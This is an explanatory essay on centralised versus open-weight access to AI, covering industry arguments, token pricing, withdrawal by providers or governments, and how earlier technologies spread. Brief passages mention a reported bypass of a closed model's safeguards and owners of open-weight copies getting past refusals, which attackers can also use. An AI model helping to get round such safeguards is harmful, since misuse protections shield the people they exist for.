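# Centralised and decentralised access to AI, and who feels the technology is done to them

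## The claim that cheap, open AI feels less imposed

Most people who use artificial intelligence (AI) have centralised access. They open an app or a website that sends their questions to a system on the provider's computers, and they use it on terms the provider can change or withdraw. Under decentralised access, many independent people or organisations can run an AI system themselves, modify it and keep it, without the developer's permission. The difference depends on who holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that turn a question into an answer. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, though its developer may keep the training data and code private. A closed model's weights stay with the developer, and everyone else uses the model through an app or a paid connection. ChatGPT runs on closed models, while the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have all published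 open-weight ones.

Some people who build AI, and some who worry about it, think the public resents AI because it is expensive and run by a few firms, and would welcome it if it were cheap and available to anyone. The resentment they describe is felt imposition, a person's sense that others brought a technology into their life without their choice or influence. This is narrower than dislike, because someone can find a technology ugly or useless without feeling that it was imposed on them.

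### Who makes the argument

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, comes closest to stating the whole claim, which he does through a historical comparison. In *All Watched Over* (2026), on the blog Windows on Theory, Barak recalls that many on the left in the 1960s hated the large computers made by companies such as IBM and regarded them as part of the military-industrial complex. A group of Californian hobbyists thought that small, cheap machines could make computing a tool of liberation, and their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer. Barak writes that AI today is again large, expensive and increasingly military, and that many people again hate and fear it. He concedes that the parallel is imperfect, since AI systems have been growing rather than shrinking. He does not mention a second gap, which is that he describes the hatred alongside the machines'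 size and cost but gives no evidence that cheap machines ended it.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has made this case twice. In July 2025, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he promised everyone a superhuman AI that would work on its owner's goals. He said others in the industry wanted instead to direct such systems centrally, automate all valuable work and leave humanity on a dole. He also said Meta would be careful about which models it opened. In August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he supported openness much more strongly. He promised free versions for billions of people, said Meta would resume releasing some open models, and warned against leaving superintelligence to a few institutions.

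The later essay's main idea is a balance of power. Zuckerberg reasons that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but that courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. He applies the same reasoning to hacking and business competition. The court argument works only if the lawyers are about equally good. But Zuckerberg also plans an auction for users who want to pay for more computing power, and a landlord who buys ten times as much as a tenant may well have the better lawyer.

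Meta has commercial reasons to favour wide distribution. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google increasingly earn money by controlling access to their best models, whereas Meta hopes that free distribution will draw developers towards Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, which Zuckerberg's essay doesn't mention, as PPC Land noted in *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*. It therefore loses little by giving models away, and doing so puts pressure on the prices of rivals who sell them. Meta had also struggled to keep up with those rivals, according to Chan and Ortutay (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. These interests explain why Meta argues for open AI, but they don't make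 the argument wrong.

OpenAI sells access to closed models, but its chief executive emphasises wide access to AI. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, writes that either a handful of companies will hold the power of superintelligence or people will hold it "in a decentralized way". OpenAI wants the second outcome and aims to achieve it by putting its AI in as many hands as possible. He adds that democratic processes, and not only AI laboratories, should settle the key decisions, and he reserves the right to trade some empowerment for safety later. His account does not include a landscape of many competing providers. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* draws the commercial conclusion that, on this reasoning, OpenAI can stay a central provider and still describe its work as decentralisation.

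Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter from July, argues for open-weight models, which its signatories define as ones that "anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". They argue that such models spare startups and universities the price of the most advanced systems, force developers to compete, and protect customers from dependence on a single supplier. They concede that a developer cannot recall weights once it has released them. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatory companies by early August and read the letter as an attempt to prevent a US government ban or limit on open models.

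Nvidia, which sells AI chips, and Microsoft, which rents out computers that use them, led the call for open-weight models, as Fortune reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026). Both earn money regardless of whose model a customer runs. OpenAI signed the letter late. Anthropic, which sells the closed model Claude, is not among the listed signatories; it opposes a ban but wants stricter safety tests for more capable open releases, eWeek reports. The letter offers control to "customers", and the customers it describes are organisations. A hospital that runs its own model no longer depends on OpenAI, but a nurse who has to use that model may notice no difference.

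The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has no model to sell, makes the claim in terms of liberty. Stanley (2025), in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, thinks the urgent question is whom AI will empower. He borrows George Orwell's distinction between tanks, which favour despots because they are costly and hard to make, and muskets, which favour democracy. Stanley thought ChatGPT resembled a tank in 2022. By 2025 he saw some hope that AI would be more like a musket, because more groups could build models and useful ones had become small enough to run locally. He proposes watching three things: how much it costs to train the models people want, whether those models run on ordinary hardware, and how healthy open-source research is.

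Stanley thinks a technology's effects depend on more than its hardware. A photocopier helps dissidents spread forbidden papers until its maker makes it print a hidden mark that traces each copy back to the machine. In his worst case, a few companies control the models everyone uses, so they can filter what people learn, shut out those they disfavour and record what everyone asks.

### The missing claim about feelings

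Nearly all of this concerns power, prices and freedom. Zuckerberg, Altman and the letter's signatories say little about whether people would *feel* differently. Zuckerberg comes closest to discussing public resentment in a passage on data centres, where he says that communities are more supportive when Meta invests in them for the long term. The remedy in that passage is money, jobs and schools, with no mention of access to AI.

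Two less prominent sources make the claim about feelings. In Mozilla AI's *The Future of AI is Personal*, a staff writer says public sentiment is faltering because "people want to have more control over AI itself". The post cites no survey, and the company makes tools for running open-weight models. Dash (2026), in *Maybe it's time for lots of little indie AIs to take over*, describes millions of people who use the big companies' AI, dislike using it and feel guilt, shame or resentment, sometimes because a company has pushed the tool into devices or software they cannot avoid. Dash proposes small AI tools made by, and accountable to, the communities that use them.

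Dash's complaint is a problem for the simple argument that cheap AI feels less imposed. The big companies already give much of their AI away, but according to Dash, these users still resent it.

Jasmine Sun, a journalist who writes about AI and its politics, goes further in *AI populism's warning shots* (2026). Sun defines AI populism as a worldview that treats AI as "an elite political project to be resisted", something out-of-touch billionaires push onto an unwilling public in order to cut jobs and watch people. Its adherents care little whether ChatGPT is useful to them or driverless taxis are somewhat safer. Sun describes how Ron Gibson, an Indiana councilman who had approved a data centre, told a planning meeting that it should bring 300 jobs, but the audience kept booing. He later woke to 13 gunshots and found a note opposing data centres on his doorstep.

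If Sun is right, a person could have excellent free AI, profit from it every day, and still feel that somebody had done it to them. Her essay is built on reporting and conversations, so it cannot show how many people think this way. She also does not settle on one cause. She writes that most people have "no real agency to shape the trajectory of the tech", which is a complaint about influence, but she also quotes the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, who thinks attitudes to new technology depend on how it affects people's incomes. The writer Brian Merchant, whom Precariat Musings quotes in *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, thinks people see AI as an extension of a system that was already unfair, and that "AI populism" is just populism. These explanations call for different remedies, and open weights are not an obvious answer to any of them. A vote would address the lack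 of influence, and a share of the money would address the effect on incomes. The unfairness Merchant describes would take much more than AI policy to fix.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people in a bad arrangement can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice. He noticed that people who can easily leave are less likely to complain, but that a complaint carries more weight when the other side knows the customer could go. A downloadable model mainly offers exit, since it lets a user drop a provider. Sun's populists lack voice. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's notes to a podcast interview, Sun later contrasted them with the factory workers of the last century, whose unions could negotiate over automation.

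Some technologies are also harder to escape than others. Economists call a technology general-purpose if it spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it, as electricity and computing did. The term comes from *General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992), which the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995. If AI is such a technology, an illustrator can refuse to use it and still lose commissions to people who do, and being able to download a model would not prevent that. Economists would count the illustrator among the affected persons, those on whom others use AI or who bear its effects, whether or not they use it themselves.

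### Four things that access can mean

Much of the confusion comes from the word "access", which can mean at least four things. One is a low price. Another is permission to use the system, from both the provider and the law. A third is possession of a copy that nobody can take back. A fourth is a say in decisions, such as which models a company releases, or whether an employer or a government office may use AI on the people it deals with.

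A free chatbot costs nothing to use, but the user doesn't possess the model. OpenAI can replace the model behind a free ChatGPT account, cap the number of questions or close the account, and the user has no copy to fall back on.

People who download an open model control their copy but have no say in how the model is trained or which models are released. According to eWeek, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer in August 2026 and designed the model to run on a Mac or PC with a single graphics card. Anyone who downloads it can alter it and keep it permanently, but had no part in deciding how Meta trained it. Earlier that year, Meta withheld the weights of a more advanced model, Muse Spark, citing safety, and users had no part in that decision either. Zuckerberg shares some authority over releases, but with Meta's own board of directors, which will approve the safety criteria.

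People can even obtain a model without its developer's permission. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers case by case, and within about a week someone had leaked them online. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, present the leak as a warning against judging a release policy by its intentions.

Seger and colleagues find that when companies promise to "democratise" AI, they may mean any of four things: letting more people use it, letting more people help develop it, spreading the profits, or spreading influence over how society governs it. The first three give people access to something, while the fourth gives them a say in decisions and can conflict with the others, since a public with real influence might vote to restrict a model. They also show that people can benefit from AI without using it. A few licensed researchers could run a drug-discovery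 system that would be dangerous if misused, and the medicines could still reach everyone.

From this they conclude that governance takes precedence, because wider use is worth having only if the people it affects want it. They would prefer that speakers who only mean "available to everyone" say "broad accessibility". One of the five authors worked at Google DeepMind, an AI developer, so this paper too has a link to the industry. Zuckerberg starts from the opposite view, that people's freedoms come first and restrictions need a strong justification. This is an old disagreement in political philosophy, and it matters for felt imposition because someone outvoted by the majority on access to a model may feel just as imposed upon as someone ignored by a company.

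Researchers use the word "democratisation" no more carefully than executives do. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) reports that, of the language processing and machine learning papers with that theme, 59% did not explain what would bring democratisation about and 75% did not state its goal. The stated goals were mostly wider access and use. In *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), Ovadya, Redman and colleagues argue instead that AI needs democratic governance before it can be called democratic.

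### The chain from supply to feeling

The proponents' claims combine into a four-step argument: cheaper or freer AI is more widely used, using it brings gains, those gains make people feel more in control, and people who feel in control feel less imposed upon. Hardly anyone defends the whole argument, and any one step could be false even if the others are true.

1. Cheaper or freer supply leads to wider use. It would count against this if the same well-educated, well-paid groups went on doing most of the using after the price had fallen to nothing, or if people who stayed away gave reasons other than cost. A low price that the provider can raise next year is weak support.

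2. Wider use brings gains to the users. The evidence against would be experiments in which people with AI did no better than people without it. It would also count if the gains were real but went to employers, or mostly to those who were ahead already.

3. Gains strengthen the feeling of control. People might get more done with AI and feel less in charge of their work. A survey in which users feel more confident than non-users would settle little, because confident people may simply be quicker to try new tools. A better test would give AI to some people at random and then ask everyone how much control they feel.

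4. A stronger feeling of control lowers felt imposition. The telling case against is the skilled daily user who still thinks AI is something billionaires are doing to the country. If resentment followed layoffs and data centres, and hardly varied with people's own use, this link would be in trouble even if the first three were sound.

The last link also depends on the unstated assumption that the user and the affected person are the same, which is often false. For example, an employer's software may reject a job applicant who has a good chatbot at home.

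Having a say in decisions about AI may reduce the sense of imposition more directly than access does. Someone who never uses a chatbot but helped decide whether a data centre came to town might feel less imposed upon than a daily user who was never consulted. A test of whether openness matters also needs to hold price constant by comparing a free closed model with a free open one. Otherwise, any goodwill towards free chatbots could be due to the price, and would not show whether people care who holds the weights.

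## What makes AI cheap and who can still withdraw it

An AI model can be cheap to use even when one company keeps the only copy, because each use costs the developer little. The developer pays a large sum once to train the model, then a small amount for the chips and electricity needed to produce each answer, a step engineers call inference.

### One large bill and many small ones

Let F stand for the cost of training, c for the cost of producing one answer, and Q for the number of answers the developer sells over the model's life. Each answer then costs, on average,

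F/Q + c

As Q grows, F/Q shrinks towards zero and the average cost approaches c. Suppose training costs $1 billion and each answer costs 0.2 cents to produce. A developer that sells a billion answers spends just over a dollar on each. One that sells a trillion spends 0.3 cents on each, including 0.1 cents for training.

Suppose a newcomer trains an equally good model for the same billion dollars but sells a tenth as many answers as the leader. Its average cost is 1.2 cents, four times the leader's. If it matches a price of 0.3 cents, it loses $900 million. The leader can charge even less, because it has already paid for training and gains from any sale above 0.2 cents. Investors who foresee this will back few newcomers. Users may therefore pay very little in a market with very few developers. The low price partly depends on there being few, because each developer needs an enormous number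 of users to spread the cost of training.

*Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that the cost of training the leading models grows 3.5-fold each year. Developers use about five times as much computing each year, while the performance that chips deliver per dollar rises by only 49%. To keep the training cost per answer (F/Q) level, a developer would have to sell 3.5 times as many answers each year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. That sum overstates F because it covers answering questions as well as training, but very few organisations could afford even a tenth of it. The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantial providers of closed models.

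The cost per answer is not always small, either. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that recent progress comes largely from models writing out much longer reasoning before they answer, and a provider has to pay for that reasoning every time. Providers count this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a difficult programming job uses far more of them than a question about dinner.

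### The same ability gets cheaper, the newest may not

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord. It accepts that hard tasks are expensive at first but argues that the expense fades quickly, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls "very roughly" five- to tenfold a year. For example, in April 2025 a small OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. By December a newer model needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

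Epoch AI acknowledges that the estimate has weaknesses. Developers often make cheap models by training them on the output of expensive ones, and such models tend to do better on standard tests than in real work, so the estimate may overstate the fall. Models below a certain size may also be unable to handle general tasks well, however well developers train them.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that the price of a token fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. The price halves every 1.1 years among the cheapest class of models (a fall of about 47% a year) and every 1.55 years among mid-priced ones (about 36% a year). These falls are much slower than those Epoch AI reports, probably because the models in each class also improve, so buyers get more from each token as well as paying less for it.

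In *The Unsustainable Subsidy*, the investor Tunguz (2026) looked at three years of list prices and found that the price of flagship models fell and then began to rise again. Buyers can get last year's capability for less each year, but they may have to pay more for the latest model if their competitors have it.

### How a downloadable rival limits the price

The developer of an open-weight model pays for training, but any company with suitable computers can download the model and sell answers from it. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) describes a group of such hosts, including Groq and Together AI, which compete on speed and price. Since the hosts never paid for training, they don't have to recover F, and competition can push their prices close to c.

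A closed provider then faces a limit. The most it can charge a particular buyer is roughly

the host's price + the cost of switching + what the quality gap is worth to that buyer

A hypothetical publisher puts a billion tokens a month through a closed model to summarise manuscripts. (All the prices here are invented.) A host offers an open-weight model at $3 per million tokens, or $3,000 a month. Switching would take $12,000 of a programmer's time, which adds $1,000 a month, or $1 per million tokens, over the year the publisher expects to stay with the host. The closed model makes fewer mistakes, which saves the publisher $2,000 of editing a month, or $2 per million tokens. The closed provider can therefore charge up to $6 per million tokens before the publisher would save money by leaving.

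If a better open-weight model halves the quality gap, the limit drops to $5. If instead the publisher expects to move again after three months, the same $12,000 comes to $4 per million tokens and the limit rises to $9. A drug company whose work the open model cannot do at all might value the gap at $50, so the open model would hardly restrain its price. Without an open-weight model, the next closed rival would set the limit, or, if there were no such rival, the value of the summaries would.

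The blog essay *Open weights are quietly closing up* compares open-weight models to generic medicines, which force drug companies to cut the price of old treatments and look for better ones. It also draws on the theory of contestable markets, which holds that even a monopolist keeps prices low if a rival could easily enter. The essay acknowledges that the theory assumes newcomers can enter without large costs they cannot recover, and training a model is such a cost. But the theory fits hosts much better than developers, because a host can rent chips, download a model and start selling. Open models limit prices only as long as somebody keeps paying to train good ones and giving them away.

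The prices below are from October and November 2026 and come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) and Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). Input is the text a customer sends, and output is the text the model writes.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Input, $ per million tokens | Output, $ per million tokens |
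|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | closed | 8.00 | 40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | closed | 4.00 | 20.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | closed | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | open | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | closed | 1.50 | 4.50 |

The cheapest model here is closed, and OpenAI charged the same as Moonshot. This is consistent with open-weight models holding prices down, but competition among closed providers could also explain it. Token prices are also a poor guide to total cost when one model needs more tokens than another for the same job. Stan reports that, according to Alibaba, the average cost of a task on the company's own workplace test fell from $4.43 with the previous model to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max.

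### Savings that buyers left unused

Buyers' choice between closed and open-weight models depends on more than price and quality. Nagle and Yue studied data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. Its customers, often companies and app makers, can change models with little effort. Closed models cost them about six times as much as open ones, which scored roughly 10% lower on standard tests and usually caught up within three to six months. Even so, closed models handled on average 80% of the customers' tokens and took more than 95% of the revenue.

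Nagle and Yue then looked for cases where customers chose a closed model although an open one was cheaper and did better on the tests. They calculated that average prices would fall by more than 70% if all these customers switched. Scaling this up to a total market of about $35 billion, they estimated the unused savings at $24.8 billion in 2025. Other methods of scaling up gave estimates from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

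The $24.8 billion is not an easy or certain saving. OpenRouter carried just under 1% of the market, and its customers may differ from other buyers. Customers who seem wasteful may also have good reasons not to switch, such as a contract that guarantees confidentiality, distrust of Chinese developers, or software that would need rewriting. Nagle and Yue say they cannot separate these motives, and buyers who did switch would spend part of the saving on the move. The finding still challenges the expectation that a cheaper supply is enough by itself, because these buyers could switch unusually easily and most of them did not.

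By mid-2026 many buyers had switched to open-weight models. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, a post on an investor's blog, puts these models at 69.1% of OpenRouter's tokens, excluding models it could not classify. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by RedMonk, a firm that studies the software industry, cites a report that Chinese open-weight models alone rose from 4.5% of companies' tokens on the service in early 2025 to 63% by the summer of 2026. Buyers seem to have been slow to switch rather than simply unwilling.

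However, token shares overstate how much spending has shifted to open models. If closed tokens still cost six times as much as open ones, the 30.9% of tokens that went to closed models would have brought in nearly three-quarters of the revenue. OpenRouter's figures also leave out people who use ChatGPT directly, and the argument about whether people feel AI is imposed on them is mostly about this group.

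### How far behind the open models are

How much the quality gap is worth depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On 3 December 2026 the lag was 93 days for the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

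Other measurements show a longer lag for open models. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. One likely explanation is that some developers train on material that resembles the public questions. If so, the three-month estimate may understate the lag.

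Whether a lag of three months or ten matters depends on the job. RedMonk argues that a model only has to be good enough, and that closed models became much more useful in November 2025. It judges that open-weight models had reached that level by the summer of 2026. Any later lag hardly matters to someone drafting letters, but it matters a great deal in a contest like Zuckerberg's imagined court case, where the other side may have the newer model.

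### What a provider or a government can take away

Free access is the easiest to withdraw. The provider pays c for every answer and earns nothing from it unless it shows advertisements, so it always has a reason to limit the number of questions or give free users a smaller model. It can tighten these restrictions when computing capacity is scarce.

Some AI companies charge more for faster access to the same model, so people who pay the normal price wait longer. Anthropic sells a version of Fable 5.2 that is up to two and a half times as fast for twice the price. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot also charges double for a version of Kimi that is two to three times as fast.

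Some models are not on general sale. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model and cost the same. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and reserves Mythos for organisations that apply and pass its checks. A person who hunts for software flaws at home may have the money for Mythos and still not qualify, so cheaper computing would not help them get it.

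Governments can also cut off access to AI. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026 to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer. Siddiqui (2026), in *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI*, notes that this included Americans, whom the order did not cover. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and objected that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without a bypass. Its other models kept working, and a successor, Fable 5.1, was publicly available by early September. But anyone who had built a product on Fable 5 lost access to the model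 that evening, and Anthropic could not have guaranteed that they would keep it.

### Developers that stop releasing weights

The supply of open-weight models can be cut off in a different way, because no developer has to release the next one. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 and kept its weights closed, though it says it will release smaller Qwen4 models. The Max line had been closed until August, when its first model with public weights came out, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. A company that had planned around open Max models therefore had about three months before the line closed again.

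Meta has been inconsistent too. RedMonk reports that it went from releasing weights on the day of an announcement to taking 96 days for one Llama model, and that it never released the weights of another, Behemoth. Chinese developers usually take 10 to 14 days. Moonshot still releases its weights, but *Open weights are quietly closing up* points to a licence condition for an earlier Kimi model that requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. DeepSeek, by contrast, has loosened its terms, and OpenAI returned to open weights in 2025 after years of closed models, so the general direction is unclear.

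Developers waver over openness because one that gives its weights away still has to pay for training, while hosts sell the answers. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its short-term cost to the developer, so a developer has to expect a later return. Some have another business that gains, such as Nvidia's chip sales or Alibaba's computer rentals. The Chinese state also supports several developers, including through an $8 billion fund. RedMonk quotes Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, who told analysts in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." A year later Amazon released the weights of Ergo, so companies evidently move towards openness as well as away from it.

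### What a copy protects, and what it takes to run one

Someone who already has a model's weights escapes most of these withdrawals. No provider can raise the price of that copy, cap its use or close the account, because there is no account. An order like the one in June could shut down Anthropic's computers, but it could not reach files on thousands of private disks. Copies of the August Qwen model went on working after Alibaba closed its successor. The owner can also get past some refusals. When what RedMonk calls "rogue OpenAI elements" attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, it asked leading closed models for help, and their safeguards made them decline. It turned instead to GLM, a Chinese open-weight model. (Attackers can use the same freedom.)

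A copy of a model gives its owner no right to the next version, though, and no access to Mythos, and it falls further behind newer models every month. A government can also make using it illegal. In July 2026 the White House floated a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Under such a ban, a company would still have the file but could no longer lawfully use it.

Owning a model also requires a computer that can run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion weights. Even if its owner compresses each weight to four bits, or half a byte, the model needs 1.5 terabytes of memory. A good graphics card for games might have 24 gigabytes, so holding the model would take more than sixty cards, plus extra memory to work in. RedMonk considers Kimi K3, which is slightly smaller, impractical to run locally. A model with 30 billion weights, compressed in the same way, needs about 15 gigabytes and fits on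 one card. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the best closed models from a year or less before. So a household with one card can own a model perhaps a year behind the best closed ones, while an organisation with a room full of chips can own one about three months behind.

The skill required varies just as much. Nagle and Yue mention free programs, such as Ollama and GPT4All, that make small models fairly easy to install and use. Running a very large model for many people takes engineers who know how to divide it among chips and keep it fast. Specialist hosts do this more cheaply than most organisations could.

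Whether buying a computer saves money depends on how heavily its owner uses it. Let H be the yearly cost of the machine and its upkeep, p the price a host charges per million tokens, and e the cost of electricity per million tokens at home. Buying beats renting when yearly use, in millions of tokens, exceeds

H / (p − e)

Suppose a computer costs $3,000 and lasts three years, and upkeep costs $200 a year, so the yearly cost H, before electricity, is $1,200. A host charges $0.50 per million tokens for the same small model that the owner can run at home for $0.10 of electricity per million. The owner breaks even at 3,000 million tokens a year. A person who asks 50 questions a day, at 2,000 tokens each including the answers, uses about 36.5 million tokens a year, which would cost about $18 from the host.

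About 82 such people would have to share the machine to justify buying it, and it would have to process 95 tokens a second day and night, even when all of them are asleep. Hosts are cheap partly because they have customers awake at every hour. For a person who already owns a suitable computer, H is close to zero and every question answered at home is cheaper, which saves about $15 a year.

Few households, then, will recoup the cost of ownership. The better reasons for it are privacy and permanence, which may be worth far more than $15 to a clinic with patients' records or a company that was using Fable 5 in June. A cheaper way to guard against losing access is to rent an open-weight model from a host and keep a copy of the weights on a disk. If that host closes or raises its price, another can run the same model. A two-terabyte disk can hold a compressed Kimi K3.1 Pro, but its owner will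 still need to find someone with the chips to run it.

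## How earlier general-purpose technologies spread and who gained

The argument for cheap AI depends on two assumptions, that a lower price brings in more users and that those users benefit. Economists can check both against about two hundred years of records on earlier technologies, including general-purpose ones such as electricity and computing. Over that time, new technologies have reached poor countries faster and faster, but the gap in use between rich and poor countries has tended to be wider for newer technologies than for older ones. Some of those who got cheap access also gained almost nothing from it.

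### When a technology arrives and how much people use it

Economists call the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a country the adoption lag. By this measure, a country has adopted the telephone once somebody there is using one, even if the only exchange is in the capital. Intensity of use is a separate measure of how much of the technology people go on to use, such as the number of telephones or kilowatt-hours of electricity, relative to the size of the economy.

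Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated how long 166 countries took to adopt 15 technologies. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies sooner. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, then separated the lag from the intensity. They used 25 technologies, from the spinning machines of 1779 to the internet, in 139 countries. If we leave out their corrections for national income and economy-wide conditions, the curve for one technology in one country is

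log of use in year t = a + b·t + c·ln(t − τ − D)

Here τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The numbers b and c are the same for every country, so countries differ only in D and a. A larger D moves the whole curve to the right, so the same history happens later. A lower a permanently lowers the curve, which represents low intensity.

The bend in the curve shows whether a country adopted late or uses the technology little. The logarithm climbs steeply just after adoption and then flattens. If a country has few telephones and the curve is still bending sharply, it probably started late. If the curve has already flattened at a low level, the country has had telephones for a long time but doesn't use them much.

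Comin and Mestieri found that the average adoption lag was 130 years for spinning machines, 47 for electricity and 6 for the internet, and that lags shrank faster outside the West than within it. But the gap in how intensively countries used each technology widened. On their fitted trend, a non-Western country uses a technology invented in 1820 at about 55% of the Western level, and one invented in 1983 at about 24%. Their "Western" group has 17 countries, including Japan.

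The personal computer is a good example of decentralised access, because anyone with the money could buy one, keep it and program it. In Barak's telling, it freed computing from IBM. It reached the average country 14 years after its invention, and most countries were within about three years of that average. But the intensity of use varied widely. Countries a tenth of the way up the ranking used personal computers at about 24% of the Western level, while those a tenth of the way from the top slightly exceeded that level.

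### How arrival everywhere can widen the gap

Suppose two countries start with an income of $1,000 per person, and a new technology raises income by 50% where people use it fully. Country A adopts it fully at once, so its income rises to $1,500. Country B waits 40 years, and throughout that time A is 1.5 times as rich. Then B adopts the technology and uses it at 80% of A's intensity. Its income rises by 40%, to $1,400, which narrows the gap from $500 to $100.

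A second, equally powerful technology then arrives. This time B waits only five years, 35 fewer than for the first, but it uses the technology at 40% of A's intensity. A's income rises by 50%, to $2,250, and B's by 20%, to $1,680. B's people are better off than before, but A is now 1.34 times as rich as B, up from 1.07. This effect will last for as long as B uses the technology less than A does, whereas the harm from a late start fades once a country catches up.

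Comin and Mestieri think that differences in how soon countries adopted new technologies, and how intensively they used them, helped widen the income gap between Western and non-Western countries. Western incomes were 1.9 times non-Western ones in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. A growth model using their estimates of adoption lags and intensity of use reproduced about 75% of that widening. Long lags explained about half of the divergence in the model in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth, shorter lags narrowed the income gap, while the growing difference in intensity widened it. When they ran the model without that growing difference, relative incomes in 2000 were almost the same as in 1820.

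The weak point is that "intensity" is whatever remains after the model accounts for income, timing and economy-wide conditions. It could reflect taxes, missing roads, a lack of credit or politicians protecting an old industry, and Comin and Mestieri don't try to say which. Individual cases also differ widely from the trend, and the year of invention explains only about 11% of the variation in intensity outside the West.

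*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, an earlier paper, seems to contradict them. In it, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that the gaps between countries in a typical technology narrow by about 4% a year, and three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. Both findings can be true, because late starters catch up as a technology ages but may settle at a lower level with each new one.

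In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the data to 31 technologies, including three generations of mobile network. They confirmed that the gap in intensity widened for technologies invented before 1990, but found that it narrowed for the mobile networks. They estimate that developing countries have reached 135% of the intensity of advanced ones for 4G, and call this leapfrogging.

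The mobile figures, though, count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, including people who own no phone, so they show where the technology has arrived rather than how much people use it. For the most similar technologies in the same dataset, the gap in use is still large, with intensity at about 43% of the advanced countries' level for mobile phones, 44% for the internet and 50% for personal computers. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI by assuming that everyone uses a free app because anyone could open it.

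### Factories that bought motors and waited

A country can also use a technology widely and gain little from it for decades. The economic historian Paul David made electricity the standard example in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which he wrote when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but productivity in American factories did not surge until the 1920s.

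In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to the machines. Many owners who bought electric motors kept this arrangement and used each motor to turn a shorter shaft for a group of machines. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes how firms gained far more when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then change their buildings. They no longer needed walls strong enough to hold up heavy shafts, so they could build light, single-storey factories. They could also arrange machines in the order of the work, so that materials stopped travelling back and forth, and alter one department without shutting down the whole plant.

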